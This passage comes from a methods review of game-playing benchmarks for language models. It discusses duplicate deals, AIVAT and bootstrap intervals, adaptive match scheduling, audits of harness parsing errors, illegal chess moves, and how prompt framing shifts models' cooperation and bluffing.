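The relative standard error also falls when a model's average win rate rises. MEMO raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 25.1% to 49.5%, which would have cut the relative error by about half even if the spread in percentage points had stayed the same.

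### Swapping seats and replaying deals

The simplest way to correct for an unfair seat is to give it to each player equally often. A player who always moved first in Dark Hex, and won 61.6% of its games as a result, would look about 82 Elo points stronger than an equal opponent. If the players swap seats after every game, this advantage cancels out, but most of the random spread remains. In Dark Hex, the variance per game would fall by only about 5%.

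Duplicate play goes further by cancelling part of the luck of the cards. Game Arena shuffles the cards for 100 hands in advance. Two models play the hands, then switch seats and replay them, so that each gets the cards the other had. Suppose model A holds two aces against model B's two kings and wins 60 big blinds. In the replay B has the aces, but A plays the kings more carefully than B did and loses only 40. Both models had the aces once, so the luck of being dealt them cancels out, and A finishes 20 big blinds ahead because it did better with the same cards.

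In general, we can write A's two results as

first result = skill + luck of the deal + other luck

second result = skill − luck of the deal + other luck

Averaging the two results removes the luck of the deal. The variance of the average is (1 + r) ÷ 2 times that of a single result, where r is the correlation between the two results. With unrelated deals, r is zero. If replaying the cards lowers r to −0.5, the variance is half what it would be with unrelated deals, as if the models had played twice as many hands.

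Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues caution that duplicate play does not eliminate luck. The cards are the same, but the models may bet differently and form different beliefs about each other, so the two plays diverge and the hands that matter most may turn out quite differently the second time.

Shadarevian and colleagues also played each deal twice, with the same random seed and the seats swapped, and kept only complete pairs. They still found a lot of noise in the results for single games, where each pairing of models had at most 20 pairs of deals. The variation in models' strengths from game to game was 0.62 times as large as the variation in overall strength between models. Correcting for noise reduced that ratio to 0.34, which suggests that nearly half of the apparent game-to-game variation was luck.

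Neil Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT, a method for poker programs that removes more of the luck by estimating how good each situation is. After each card, the evaluator compares the estimated value of the new situation with the average over all the cards that might have come, and subtracts the difference:

adjusted result = actual result − (value after the card − average value over all possible cards)

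In Kuhn poker, suppose the evaluator estimates that the 1 is worth −1 chip, the 2 is worth 0 and the 3 is worth +1, so the average is zero. A player who draws the 3 and wins two chips has an adjusted result of 2 − 1 = 1, because one of the chips came from having a good card. A player who draws the 1 and loses one chip has an adjusted result of −1 − (−1) = 0, because that loss was expected.

The three cards are equally likely, so the corrections average out to zero. This is true even if the estimates are bad, so a poor estimate removes less of the luck but can't favour either player in the long run. In full poker, the evaluator repeats the correction each time new cards appear.

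AIVAT can correct for a player's own random choices in the same way, but the evaluator then has to know how likely the player was to choose each action. These probabilities are often available for conventional poker programs, but for a language model that reasons at length before it acts, the evaluator would have to estimate them by repeating the same decision many times. Correcting for the cards is therefore much easier with language models than correcting for their random choices.

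### Resampling whole episodes

Researchers often calculate intervals with a bootstrap, which uses the recorded results to simulate repeating the tournament. For poker, a program draws episodes at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as the original tournament. It calculates BB/100 for this sample, then repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the scores forms the interval.

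Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resample whole 100-hand episodes because the hands within an episode are related. Treating them as independent can make the interval far too narrow. If any two hands in an episode have a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the episode's average is

1 + 99 × 0.01 ≈ 2

times what it would be with independent hands, and the true margin is about 40% wider. The same reasoning applies to duplicate deals. Shadarevian and colleagues resample both plays of a deal together, since separating them would discard the relation that made the pairing useful.

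A bootstrap reproduces only the variation already in the record. If a provider changes its model the following week, or if all the matches used the same faulty software, the interval will not reflect the effect. GPT-5.2's interval of 40 to 54 BB/100 is an estimate of its win rate with new cards but the same models, prompt and harness.

### Fewer one-sided matches

A full round-robin wastes many matches. If one model has won all ten games against another, thirty more will probably add little information, while two nearly equal models may need hundreds of games to tell apart. The Unified Leaderboard's adaptive scheduler is meant to avoid this waste.

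The scheduler fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results of each game and calculates its confidence that the model in front really is stronger:

confidence = Φ(estimated gap ÷ standard error of the gap)

Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability, so a gap of two standard errors gives a confidence of about 98%. Up to 95%, the pair keeps its full quota of matches. Above that, the scheduler keeps this share of it:

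share kept = 1 − (20 × (confidence − 0.95))³

The pair keeps 78% of its quota at 98% confidence and 49% at 99%, and the share falls to zero as confidence approaches 100%. The scheduler recalculates this share about every four minutes. A lucky streak might stop a comparison too soon, but the matches resume if later results lower the confidence.

The models played 147,015 matches, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 that full quotas would have required. Pairs within 40 Elo points used 96% of their quotas, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. The reduction depends on the size of the quotas, which Plomecka and colleagues chose for practical reasons rather than by calculating the sample size needed. Larger quotas would probably have made the reduction look larger.

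The scheduler also counted each match in the two team games, where two copies of one model play two copies of another, as four separate results. This makes the standard error look about half its true size. A lead of one standard error, which should give 84% confidence, then looks like a lead of two and gives 98%, so the scheduler cuts matches too soon. Plomecka and colleagues report the error and calculate that adaptive scheduling saved 61.9% in the other eight games. Even if every scheduled pair in the team games had played its full quota, the total saving would have been 53.3%. The error therefore matters more for the reliability of the team-game results than for the case for adaptive scheduling.

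To measure how much accuracy the scheduler loses, Plomecka and colleagues replayed it on the results of an earlier chess tournament with 18 models and 6,120 games. It used 1,462 of the games and put 1.1% of pairs in a different order from the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly changed the order of 2.1%. Because the full tournament's ranking was also partly due to luck, they also simulated tournaments in which they knew each model's true strength. With 30 models, playing the full quota of matches put 98.1% of pairs in the right order, while the scheduler put 97.4% in the right order with 71% fewer matches. The saving seems worth the small loss of accuracy, though a benchmark meant to separate two closely matched models should still have them play as many games as is practical.

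Each rating on the Unified Leaderboard rests on thousands of matches, so luck has only a small effect on the overall ranking. The 95% intervals are about 14 Elo points wide on average, which is narrow enough to separate 693 of the 741 pairs of models. When 16 newer models joined, only 2 of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models switched order, but this was not an independent repetition because many of their matches were the same as before. The matches cost $1.44 million in fees to run the models, 72.5% of it for poker.

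## Can the testing software decide the result?

Testing software may cut a model's reply short, misread it or replace it with another move, and the results will look as if the model had chosen badly. Playing more games makes a score more precise, but it can't remove an error that the software repeats in every game. In one published study, errors of this kind produced several of the main findings.

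### An audit of 1,855 games

Pechon-Elkins and Chun released that study in March 2026 and later corrected it after comparing the recorded moves with the models' raw replies. Seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, had played 1,855 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Four of the five types of game were supposed to test different parts of theory of mind. The fifth, an auction, required strategy but no theory of mind and was included for comparison.

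The harness limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models trained to reason at length write hidden reasoning before they answer, and this counted towards the limit. Kimi K2 often reached the limit before answering, so the harness received nothing. The parsers then entered a move in place of the missing answer without recording the failure.

| Game | What a player does | What the parser entered | Kimi K2's invalid moves |
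|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic Claim** | claims a number at least as high as its secret one, and may challenge the other player's claim | a claim of 1, and a challenge to any claim of 5 or 6 | 99.5% |
| **Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma** | cooperates or defects, for 15 rounds | defection | 78% |
| **Say the Same Thing** | tries to pick the same word as its partner | a stray word | 83% |
| **Text-Dixit** | gives a clue to a scene and predicts how confident its partner's guess will be, or makes the guess | fixed values | 86% |
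| **Auction** | bids for an item, knowing only what it is worth to itself | half of that value | 89% |

Kimi K2 was the worst affected model, but GPT-5-mini also returned empty replies on 1,101 of its 1,280 turns in Strategic Claim. Across all seven models, the parsers supplied 29.7% of the moves in that game and 12.6% of those in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kimi K2.5, the version after Kimi K2, returned no empty replies in a later test, so a limit that causes them in one version of a model may not do so in another.

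Some of the substituted moves looked like deliberate strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi K2 seemed to cooperate at first and then turn on its partners, with its cooperation falling from 77% to 5% over the 15 rounds. More replies came back empty as the games went on, rising from 82 of 1,600 in the first two rounds to 239 of 1,600 in the ninth and tenth. The first version of the study mistakenly credited the model with strategic timing. The other models mostly cooperated, and defecting against a cooperator earns five points to the partner's zero. None of them won or drew a game against Kimi K2.

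In the auction, the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and each player's value is a random number from 0 to 100. If the opponent always bids half its value, its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. A bid of b then wins with probability b ÷ 50, and a player with value v expects to earn

(v − b) × b ÷ 50

This is highest when b is half of v, so bidding half is the equilibrium strategy. The parser also entered half of v as the bid when a reply was empty, so a model that returned nothing appeared to bid perfectly.

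The first version also reported that the models' bluffing settled close to a theoretical target of 34%. (The target was wrong too, as a later solution of the game showed.) In the last two rounds of Strategic Claim, the recorded bluff rate for players holding a 1, 2 or 3 was indeed 34.4%. But 268 of those 806 decisions were empty replies, which the parser had turned into honest or low claims. In the other 538, the models bluffed 51.5% of the time, and

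0.515 × 538 ÷ 806 ≈ 0.344

The match with the target was therefore a coincidence that depended on how many replies were empty.

In Say the Same Thing, the parser sometimes took the word "word" from an unfinished reply, and "word" became the second most common word the players agreed on. Even without this error, the game couldn't have ranked the models, because both players always received the same score. Every game was therefore a draw, and every model's rating was exactly 1500.

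### Checking every move

To separate real moves from substitutes, Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried to recover an action from each raw reply and compared it with the recorded one. They counted a move as valid only if the two matched, so an empty reply always failed. A model kept its rating in a game only if at least half of its moves were valid. This rule removed Kimi K2's ratings in every game, GPT-5-mini's in Strategic Claim and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in Text-Dixit.

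The check also caught errors in replies that did contain an answer. When a bid in the auction wasn't in the required format, a backup parser recorded the first number it found in the text. The parser overwrote between 1% and 11% of the bids from three models that had answered every time.

Even when the recorded action matches the reply, it is weak evidence if the reply is incomplete. Many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies in Strategic Claim broke off during its reasoning, and the parser took an action from the unfinished text. About 80% of its moves passed the check, but some may have been options raised in the reasoning that would not have been the model's final choice. Pechon-Elkins and Chun advise caution with these results.

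### How silent opponents distort ratings

A silent model is very easy to beat in Strategic Claim. The higher claim earns 3 points and a tie earns 1. A player that wrongly challenges an honest claim loses 2 points, and the accused player gains 2. The parser's claim of 1 can't beat any claim, and its challenges to every 5 and 6 give points to honest opponents. Over the six equally likely secret numbers, a player that always tells the truth and never challenges therefore averages

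(1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5) ÷ 6 ≈ 3.3 points per round

while the silent model loses half a point. The other five models scored between 82% and 100% against the two mostly silent ones, but between 35% and 66% against each other.

After the correction, the spread of ratings in this game fell from 626 points to 136. Most of the drop came from removing the two lowest-rated models, since the other five had spanned only 190 points before the correction.

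Pechon-Elkins and Chun also report that wins over silent opponents had inflated those five models' ratings by 43 to 176 points, but much of this difference comes from how the ratings are scaled. The ratings average 1500, so removing two models far below that average lowers the other five by about 135 points on average, regardless of how they played. The gaps between the five are more informative. Claude Haiku stayed first, and its lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 27 points to 45, but Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 44 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62 ahead. The standard errors are about 40 points, so even the corrected order of the two Gemini models is uncertain.

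Silent opponents can also create a false pattern among models whose own replies were fine. The first version of the study reported a correlation of −0.95 between bluffing skill and skill at predicting a partner's confidence, suggesting a trade-off between them. Among the four models with reliable replies in both games, the correlation is −0.98 with the original ratings but only −0.36 with ratings based on valid games. Four models are too few to show whether the two skills are correlated, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the finding.

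### Illegal moves in chess

An empty reply caused by a length limit provides almost no evidence about strategy, but an illegal move is harder to interpret. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models from spring 2025 or earlier played chess against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, the model could ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost the game if it gave three invalid replies at one step or took ten steps without moving.

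Each model played 30 games. Among the 44 models that scored above zero, the average results were:

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| **Won by checkmate** | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| **Drew** | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| **Lost by checkmate** | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| **Lost through failed replies** | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Another 35 models lost every game through failed replies. The random opponent rarely won through its chess moves, so the weaker models' results depended mainly on whether they could operate the software. In a wider set of games, about 62% of invalid replies contained no action the parser could recognise, and the other 38% were illegal moves.

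DeepSeek-R1 scored only 32% over 31 games, but it lost 18 of them through failed replies. It won seven of the other 13 and drew six, a score of 77%. That figure probably overstates its playing strength, because long, difficult games give a model more chances to make an invalid reply and so are more likely to be excluded.

Kolasani and colleagues also tried having a second model write the final reply. GPT-4.1 read suggestions from DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, then chose the action. The team scored 63% and finished every game. A similar team with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79%, while that model alone scored 42%. Since GPT-4.1 alone scored 44% and GPT-4.1 mini 30%, the reasoning models probably supplied many of the good moves, and their solo scores probably understated how well they could play.

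Newer models make fewer of these errors, though they still differ widely. In Game Arena, where a chess model gets three retries before it loses, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted the retries each model needed per game. The two Gemini 3 models averaged fewer than 0.2, and GPT-5.2 usually needed less than one. OpenAI's o3 and the two Grok models needed about 0.5 to 1.7. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. A common error was leaving the king in check.

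### Is a rule error a strategic failure?

In chess, an illegal move is often a strategic failure as well. A player who leaves the king in check has overlooked a threat and so can't plan for it. Models make more illegal moves, and so need more retries, once the game has left the openings they may have memorised, which fits this explanation. Weak play may also cause some of the retries, because losing positions contain more checks.

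A legal move in the wrong format is much weaker evidence about a model's strategy. Formatting matters to a company that wants to run a model unattended, and Kolasani and colleagues deliberately include instruction-following in what they measure. But readers can't tell from a single score whether a model lost because it misread the position or because it wrote three sentences where the parser expected one command, so evaluators should report formatting losses separately.

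Test designers also have to decide how to handle a failed reply, and every option can skew the results. Game Arena's chess harness ends the game as a loss for the model, which usually hurts it much more than a poor move would. Its poker harness checks or folds for the model, which can be too lenient. GPT-5 mini lost more than a player who always folds, so it would have scored better by never giving a valid reply. Shadarevian and colleagues substitute a random legal move, which can be better or worse than what the model would have chosen. Their harness did this so rarely that it can hardly have affected the ranking.

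Slow replies raise the same problem. When o4-mini played a weak chess engine at high reasoning effort, it scored 61% over 27 games, but six more games ended because it took longer than ten minutes to reply. Counting those six as losses lowers its score to 50%, a difference of about 78 Elo points. Kolasani and colleagues say they counted timeouts against the engine as losses, but their game count for this match excludes the six timeouts.

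### What the harness provides

Game Arena's chess harness withholds the list of legal moves, so its models have to work out the legal moves as well as choose between them. Kolasani and colleagues tested how much such information matters by changing their harness for two models, both at low reasoning effort. Each score comes from 30 games against the random opponent:

| What the model receives | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
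|---|---|---|
| **Board diagram and legal moves, on request** | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| **Board diagram and legal moves, in every prompt** | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| **Board in compact chess notation and legal moves, on request** | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| **Board in compact chess notation, no legal moves** | 36.7% | 86.7% |

o4-mini always leads Grok, but by anywhere from 12 to 50 percentage points. Luck could explain much of Grok's ten-point gain in the second row, but not o4-mini's 23-point gain. Fewer failed replies can't explain o4-mini's gain either, because it lost none of its 74 games with the standard harness to failed replies. When it was given the information up front, it turned more draws into wins, so the harness seems to have changed how well it played.

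### Thinking time and advice

Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Against the random chess player, o4-mini scored 71% at low effort (about 680 tokens per move), 84% at medium (about 2,160) and 96% at high (about 5,700). A limit of 1,024 tokens would probably have cut off many of its replies at medium and high effort.

Shadarevian and colleagues measured the effect of effort settings in their card games by running models from four families at low and high effort, on identical deals and against the same opponents. The high-effort version won more chips in every family, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was too big to attribute to luck. It slightly exceeds the 0.47-chip gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main ranking, so a ranking that doesn't state the effort setting leaves out something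 as important as the model version. Game Arena uses each maker's default settings, which is a reasonable test of the product most customers receive but also rewards companies that set a high-effort default.

Strategic advice in the prompt can matter at least as much. Besides recommending equilibrium play in its poker prompt, Game Arena asks models to explain their decisions with professional concepts such as pot odds, which compare the cost of a call with the size of the pot. This may improve the play of a model that knows these concepts but wouldn't have applied them unprompted. In the MEMO experiments, prompts that included lessons from earlier games roughly doubled GPT-4o-mini's win rate. Even if every model gets the same advice, it may still narrow the gap between a model that needed it and one that didn't.

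### When corrections change little

Software errors can leave the ranking almost unchanged. After their tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues checked their game engine and rulebooks and found one serious bug and several mistakes in the written rules. Twelve rulebooks were wrong about when a player pays a hidden cost, and others left out details such as whether a prize card was random. When the researchers reran games with the corrected engine and text, none of the twelve models moved by more than one place. Leaving out the affected games didn't change which models were in the top, middle and bottom groups.

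The main reason is probably that these errors affected both players. The two models in a match read the same faulty rules and swapped seats, so neither gained a consistent advantage. The benchmark also has fifty games, so a flaw in one of them had little effect on the overall result. One model may still cope better than another with an ambiguous rule, but the reruns suggest that this made little difference here.

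The token limit in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study was far more damaging because it mainly affected models that reasoned at length. In Strategic Claim, Kimi K2 gave 1,274 empty replies and Claude Haiku gave none, so counting each model's empty replies would have exposed the problem immediately.

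## What happens when only the wording changes?

A prompt can present Kuhn poker as a card game, a spy mission or a fight between gladiators without changing any rule or payoff. This choice of story and wording is the game's framing. To test whether framing matters, researchers keep the rules, payoffs and opponents fixed, rewrite the prompt and run the games again. They compare how the models behave and rank under each version. If the ranking changes, a leaderboard that uses only one prompt ranks the models partly by how well that prompt suits them.

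There were good reasons to suspect that small changes to a prompt could affect results. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2024), in which changes to spacing, capital letters and separators moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In the same year, tests with GAMA-Bench, a suite of games for groups of language models, also included rewritten prompts.

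### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. Suppose four models finish in these orders under two prompts:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | A | B | C | D |
| **Prompt 2** | B | A | D | C |

Four models make six pairs. Both prompts put A and B ahead of C and D, so they agree on four pairs. They disagree about A and B, and about C and D. The correlation is

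τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs = (4 − 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average. A variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator when some models tie.

### Five versions of Kuhn poker

Xie and colleagues used tau-b to compare the leaderboards from five differently worded prompts for Kuhn poker. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, played a round-robin tournament under each prompt, in matches of three hands. One prompt was about gladiators, one imitated a technical system, one included a promise of spiritual enlightenment, one was chatty and one was written as a briefing for a spy. Xie and colleagues report that the correlations varied widely across the ten pairs of leaderboards and that models often swapped places.

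Some of this reshuffling must be luck. Two random rankings of six models, without ties, have a negative correlation half the time, so a negative value is weak evidence that a new prompt has reversed the models' true order. The results of three hands of Kuhn poker also depend heavily on the cards. Xie and colleagues don't say how many games each tournament had, and they don't describe running the same prompt twice to compare the rankings. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the reshuffling came from the wording.

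The prompts also differ in more than wording, although Xie and colleagues call them nearly equivalent. The gladiator prompt demands "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance", and the spy prompt recommends "deception protocols", which sounds like advice to bluff. The enlightenment prompt describes folding as a sign of wisdom. Only the chatty prompt states that the two players can't hold the same card.

Even the aim differs slightly between the two prompts. In the chatty version, whoever has the most chips after three hands wins, while in the technical version the goal is to win as many chips as possible. In the chatty version, a player who has won two chips before the last hand can secure the match by folding to a bet, even if calling would earn more chips on average. A model that follows each prompt closely should therefore sometimes play the two versions differently. The experiment is a good reason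 to distrust a leaderboard based on one prompt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

### A bluffing game in three wordings

Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran a smaller experiment with two models and a simpler measure, the bluff rate. They used Strategic Claim, their game of secret numbers and challenges, in which a bluff is a claim above the player's own number. The original prompt used a story about claims and challenges, a second described the game in formal academic language, and a third gave little more than the payoffs. Each model played ten games against itself with each prompt. These are the bluff rates for players with a secret number of 1, 2 or 3:

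| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original story** | 7.9% | 58.8% |
| **Formal description** | 67.4% | 58.9% |
| **Minimal description** | 65.0% | 57.7% |

Each figure rests on about 100 decisions. Decisions within a game may be related, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones. But even if each game counted as only one observation, the jump in GPT-4o-mini's rate would be more than three standard errors. The result for Claude Haiku is less certain than it looks, because samples of this size could miss a real shift of up to about 14 percentage points.

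The wording also affects comparisons between models. In the main tournament, which used the original story, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 10.9% of the time, less than any other model with usable replies, while the highest rate was 73.2%. With one of the other prompts, GPT-4o-mini might have been near the top. It would also have looked closer to optimal play, because one equilibrium strategy bluffs with every 1 and 2 but never with a 3, or two-thirds of the time. But a matching rate doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini bluffed with the right numbers.

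It is unclear which part of the wording caused the jump. Only the original prompt used the word "bluff", and it included a worked example of one. The other two showed the current range of legal claims each round, so a player with a 2 saw that it could claim anything from 2 to 6. The original gave the range as 1 to 6 and explained the lower limit in the text. The word "bluff" may have made GPT-4o-mini less likely to bluff, or the reminder that higher claims were legal may have made it more likely to. Pechon-Elkins and Chun say that separating these explanations would require varying each feature independently.

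Because each model played itself, the opponent changed along with the prompt. If a new wording also makes the opponent challenge less often, bluffing becomes more profitable, and a higher bluff rate may be a sensible response. Testing against a fixed opponent would remove this complication. The first version of the study reported a bluff rate of zero for both models under both new prompts because the analysis mistakenly counted missing data as zeros.

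### Business partners and friends

Larger samples are available for a simpler game, in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compared a story about a business meeting with one about friends seeking a compromise. In a 2004 experiment with people, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had already found that the name of a Prisoner's Dilemma affected how often participants cooperated.

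Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no models themselves. They read cooperation rates off the charts of a 2024 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, who had queried each model 300 times for every combination of game and story. The models are old, but the shifts are enormous:

| Cooperation, business → friends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
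| **Snowdrift** | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| **Prisoner's Delight** | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

To put such shifts on one scale, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define strategic robustness. Let p be the probability of an action under one story, q its probability under the other, and m the average of the two. They calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, by summing over both actions:

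D = ½ × Σ p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × Σ q × log₂(q ÷ m)

robustness = 1 − D

A model that behaves identically under both stories has a robustness score of 1, and one that switches completely scores 0. GPT-4's switch in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives it a score of about 0.05. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate nearly quadruples in the same game, but it still scores about 0.94 because moderate shifts lower the score only slightly. Readers therefore need the cooperation rates as well as the robustness score.

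The published averages are milder than the table suggests because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shrank every effect by 30% as a precaution. With the shrinkage, average robustness is 0.78 and cooperation rises by 31 percentage points. Without it, robustness is about 0.69 and the rise is 44 points. Shrinking the effects can't test whether they are real, since a nonzero difference multiplied by 0.7 is still nonzero. Errors in reading the charts are possible, but they could hardly produce a jump from 0% to 99%.

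GPT-3.5 was the most robust of the three models, yet it made some of the worst choices. In Prisoner's Delight, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, but GPT-3.5 usually defected under both stories. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues rightly treat robustness as separate from competence, because a model that ignores the payoffs can be perfectly robust.

### Taking the story away

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,535 scenarios about high-stakes decisions, most of them involving AI. In one, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. In another, two psychiatrists decide whether to explain a drug's risks properly or rush patients into a trial. Each scenario has the payoff structure of a standard game with two players and two actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken (where the worst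 result comes when neither player gives way). GPT-5.1 wrote and filtered the scenarios.

The researchers first added numerical payoffs to the stories. Across 14 models, equilibrium outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken became 7.7 percentage points more common, while outcomes with the highest total payoff became 10.6 points less common. The GPT-5 models and three others reached these highest-payoff outcomes 15 to 30 points less often, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o barely changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast reached them more often.

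Removing the story had a much larger effect. When the models saw only a payoff table and two actions labelled A and B, mutual defection between copies of the same model rose from about 29% of Prisoner's Dilemmas to 91%. Mutual cooperation fell from about 50% to 3%, and it disappeared in 12 of the 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5, the most cooperative model with the stories, went from 98% mutual cooperation to none. When Cobben and colleagues repeated the original test on a sample of scenarios, the models' overall scores typically changed by only 1.6 points, so chance can't explain these shifts.

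Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected against itself in 100% of the bare versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in only 9% of the versions told as stories. It scored 87% on a separate test of whether models could identify equilibria, so models' cooperation wasn't simply a failure to recognize the structure of the game behind the story.

The story may also have given the model a reason to cooperate. In the drug trial, the payoffs belong to the two psychiatrists, but cutting corners also endangers patients, who are not players. The bare table keeps the same payoffs but leaves out the patients. A model that cares about them would cooperate in the story and might defect in the table without being inconsistent.

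Removing the story had different effects in other games. In Chicken, the average results hardly changed. In the Coordination game, where both players want to make the same choice and don't care which, success rose by 18 points, probably because "A" is an obvious option for both to pick. Success fell by 23 points in Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to match but prefer different options.

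Cobben and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options in the Coordination scenarios. Success fell by 10.5 points on average, though by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rightly take the drop as a sign that models rely on position instead of meaning, but choosing the first option is sensible if a player can expect the other to do the same. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a standard named Alpha over one named Beta for this reason. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. They depend on labels and order, so in a coordination game the wording can be part of the strategic problem.

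### Finding the equilibrium in a story

A model's values matter less if the test asks it to analyse a game rather than play it. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers all 144 types of game with two players, two actions each and no ties between payoffs. For each type, GPT-4o wrote five stories on subjects such as business, law and transport, and people reviewed them. The model under test had to name the equilibrium or equilibria, so the correct answer didn't depend on whether the model preferred to cooperate.

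In the plain numerical versions, Qwen3-32B gave fully correct answers 99% of the time and o3-mini 93%. GPT-4o did so 52% of the time when it answered at once and 80% when prompted to reason step by step. Wang and colleagues found that performance was vulnerable to changes in the story, and that models outside the leading group struggled to transfer their reasoning between contexts. If the story conveys the payoffs clearly, a wrong answer here is a failure of analysis, whereas a cooperative move in actual play may reflect generosity.

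### When paraphrasing changes little

These experiments changed the story, the relationship between the players or the information in the prompt. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) also tested paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the story. The models played repeated social dilemmas, such as deciding each month whether to violate users' privacy for a competitive advantage. In the main experiments the opponent always cooperated or always defected, so a new prompt couldn't change the opponent's behaviour.

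The paraphrase test covered two versions of the games, with three paraphrases of each prompt. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each played every paraphrase five times. On average, payoffs moved by 2.1 percentage points and cooperation by 1.8. The changes also varied little across the twelve comparisons, with standard deviations of 3.2 points for payoffs and 2.4 for cooperation. This is good evidence of stability, but only for two models in two settings. A model that almost always defects in a setting will also look stable there, because it has little room to change.

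Changing the story in the same study had a far larger effect. With a moral story instead of a neutral one, GPT-4o's cooperation rose from 20% to 68%, and its payoff fell from 80% to 32% of the available range. All nine models cooperated more and earned less. Most of them also cooperated more with a business partner than with a competitor, much as the models in Lorè and Heydari's experiment cooperated more with friends.

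However, the ranking by payoff hardly changed. In the average payoffs that Backmann and colleagues report for nine models, 33 of the 36 pairs of models are in the same order in the neutral and moral versions (a Kendall correlation of 0.83). Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 lead both lists. A change of framing can therefore cut scores heavily without changing the ranking much, so evaluators need to check both.

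### Measurement error or a property of the model?

Some researchers treat framing effects as measurement error. On this view, each prompt gives an imperfect reading of the same underlying skill, and the remedy is to average over several prompts. Suppose a model's true win rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the games are independent and we spread them evenly over the prompts, then roughly

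variance of the score = variance between prompts ÷ number of prompts + variance per game ÷ number of games

For a model that wins about half its games, 1,600 games with one prompt give a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. Almost all of that comes from the wording, so adding more games with the same prompt would barely reduce it. Spreading the same 1,600 games over five prompts reduces it to about ±9 points.

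The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the wordings that matter, but nobody has defined which wordings those are. An average can also describe behaviour that never occurs. GPT-4 cooperated 49% of the time on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but almost never in one story and almost always in the other.

There is also no obvious neutral prompt to use instead. Xie and colleagues gave two other models prompts and stored lessons that had helped GPT-4o-mini. In a negotiation over two dollars, this material raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's win rate by 35 points and Grok 4 Fast's by 23. Grok's win rate fell by 8 points in Briscola and 6 in Kuhn poker, though luck may explain drops of that size. A prompt that helps some models more than others can change their ranking.

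The opposing view is that sensitivity to framing is a real property of the model. A competent strategist should respond to the payoffs, not the story, so a model that switches from defection to cooperation when the same game involves friends has a weakness. Averaging across wordings would hide this weakness from a company planning to use the model in negotiations, where the other side can choose a friendly tone. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues take this view and recommend testing models with families of prompts and reporting robustness separately from skill.

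This standard is too strict when the story contains relevant information. In the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues list, both players get 10 if they cooperate. A lone cooperator gets 2, a lone defector gets 5, and two defectors get 3 each. If the other player cooperates with probability x, cooperating is better when

10x + 2(1 − x) > 5x + 3(1 − x)

which is true whenever x is above 1/6. A friend is probably more likely to cooperate than a business rival, so a good strategist may cooperate more readily with the friend.

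That explanation fails for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the friend does, and for Snowdrift, where defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points instead of 5. Something else must have caused GPT-4's near-total switch in these two games. It may have misread the incentives, imitated how friends behave in its training data, or given weight to the friend's payoff as well as its own.

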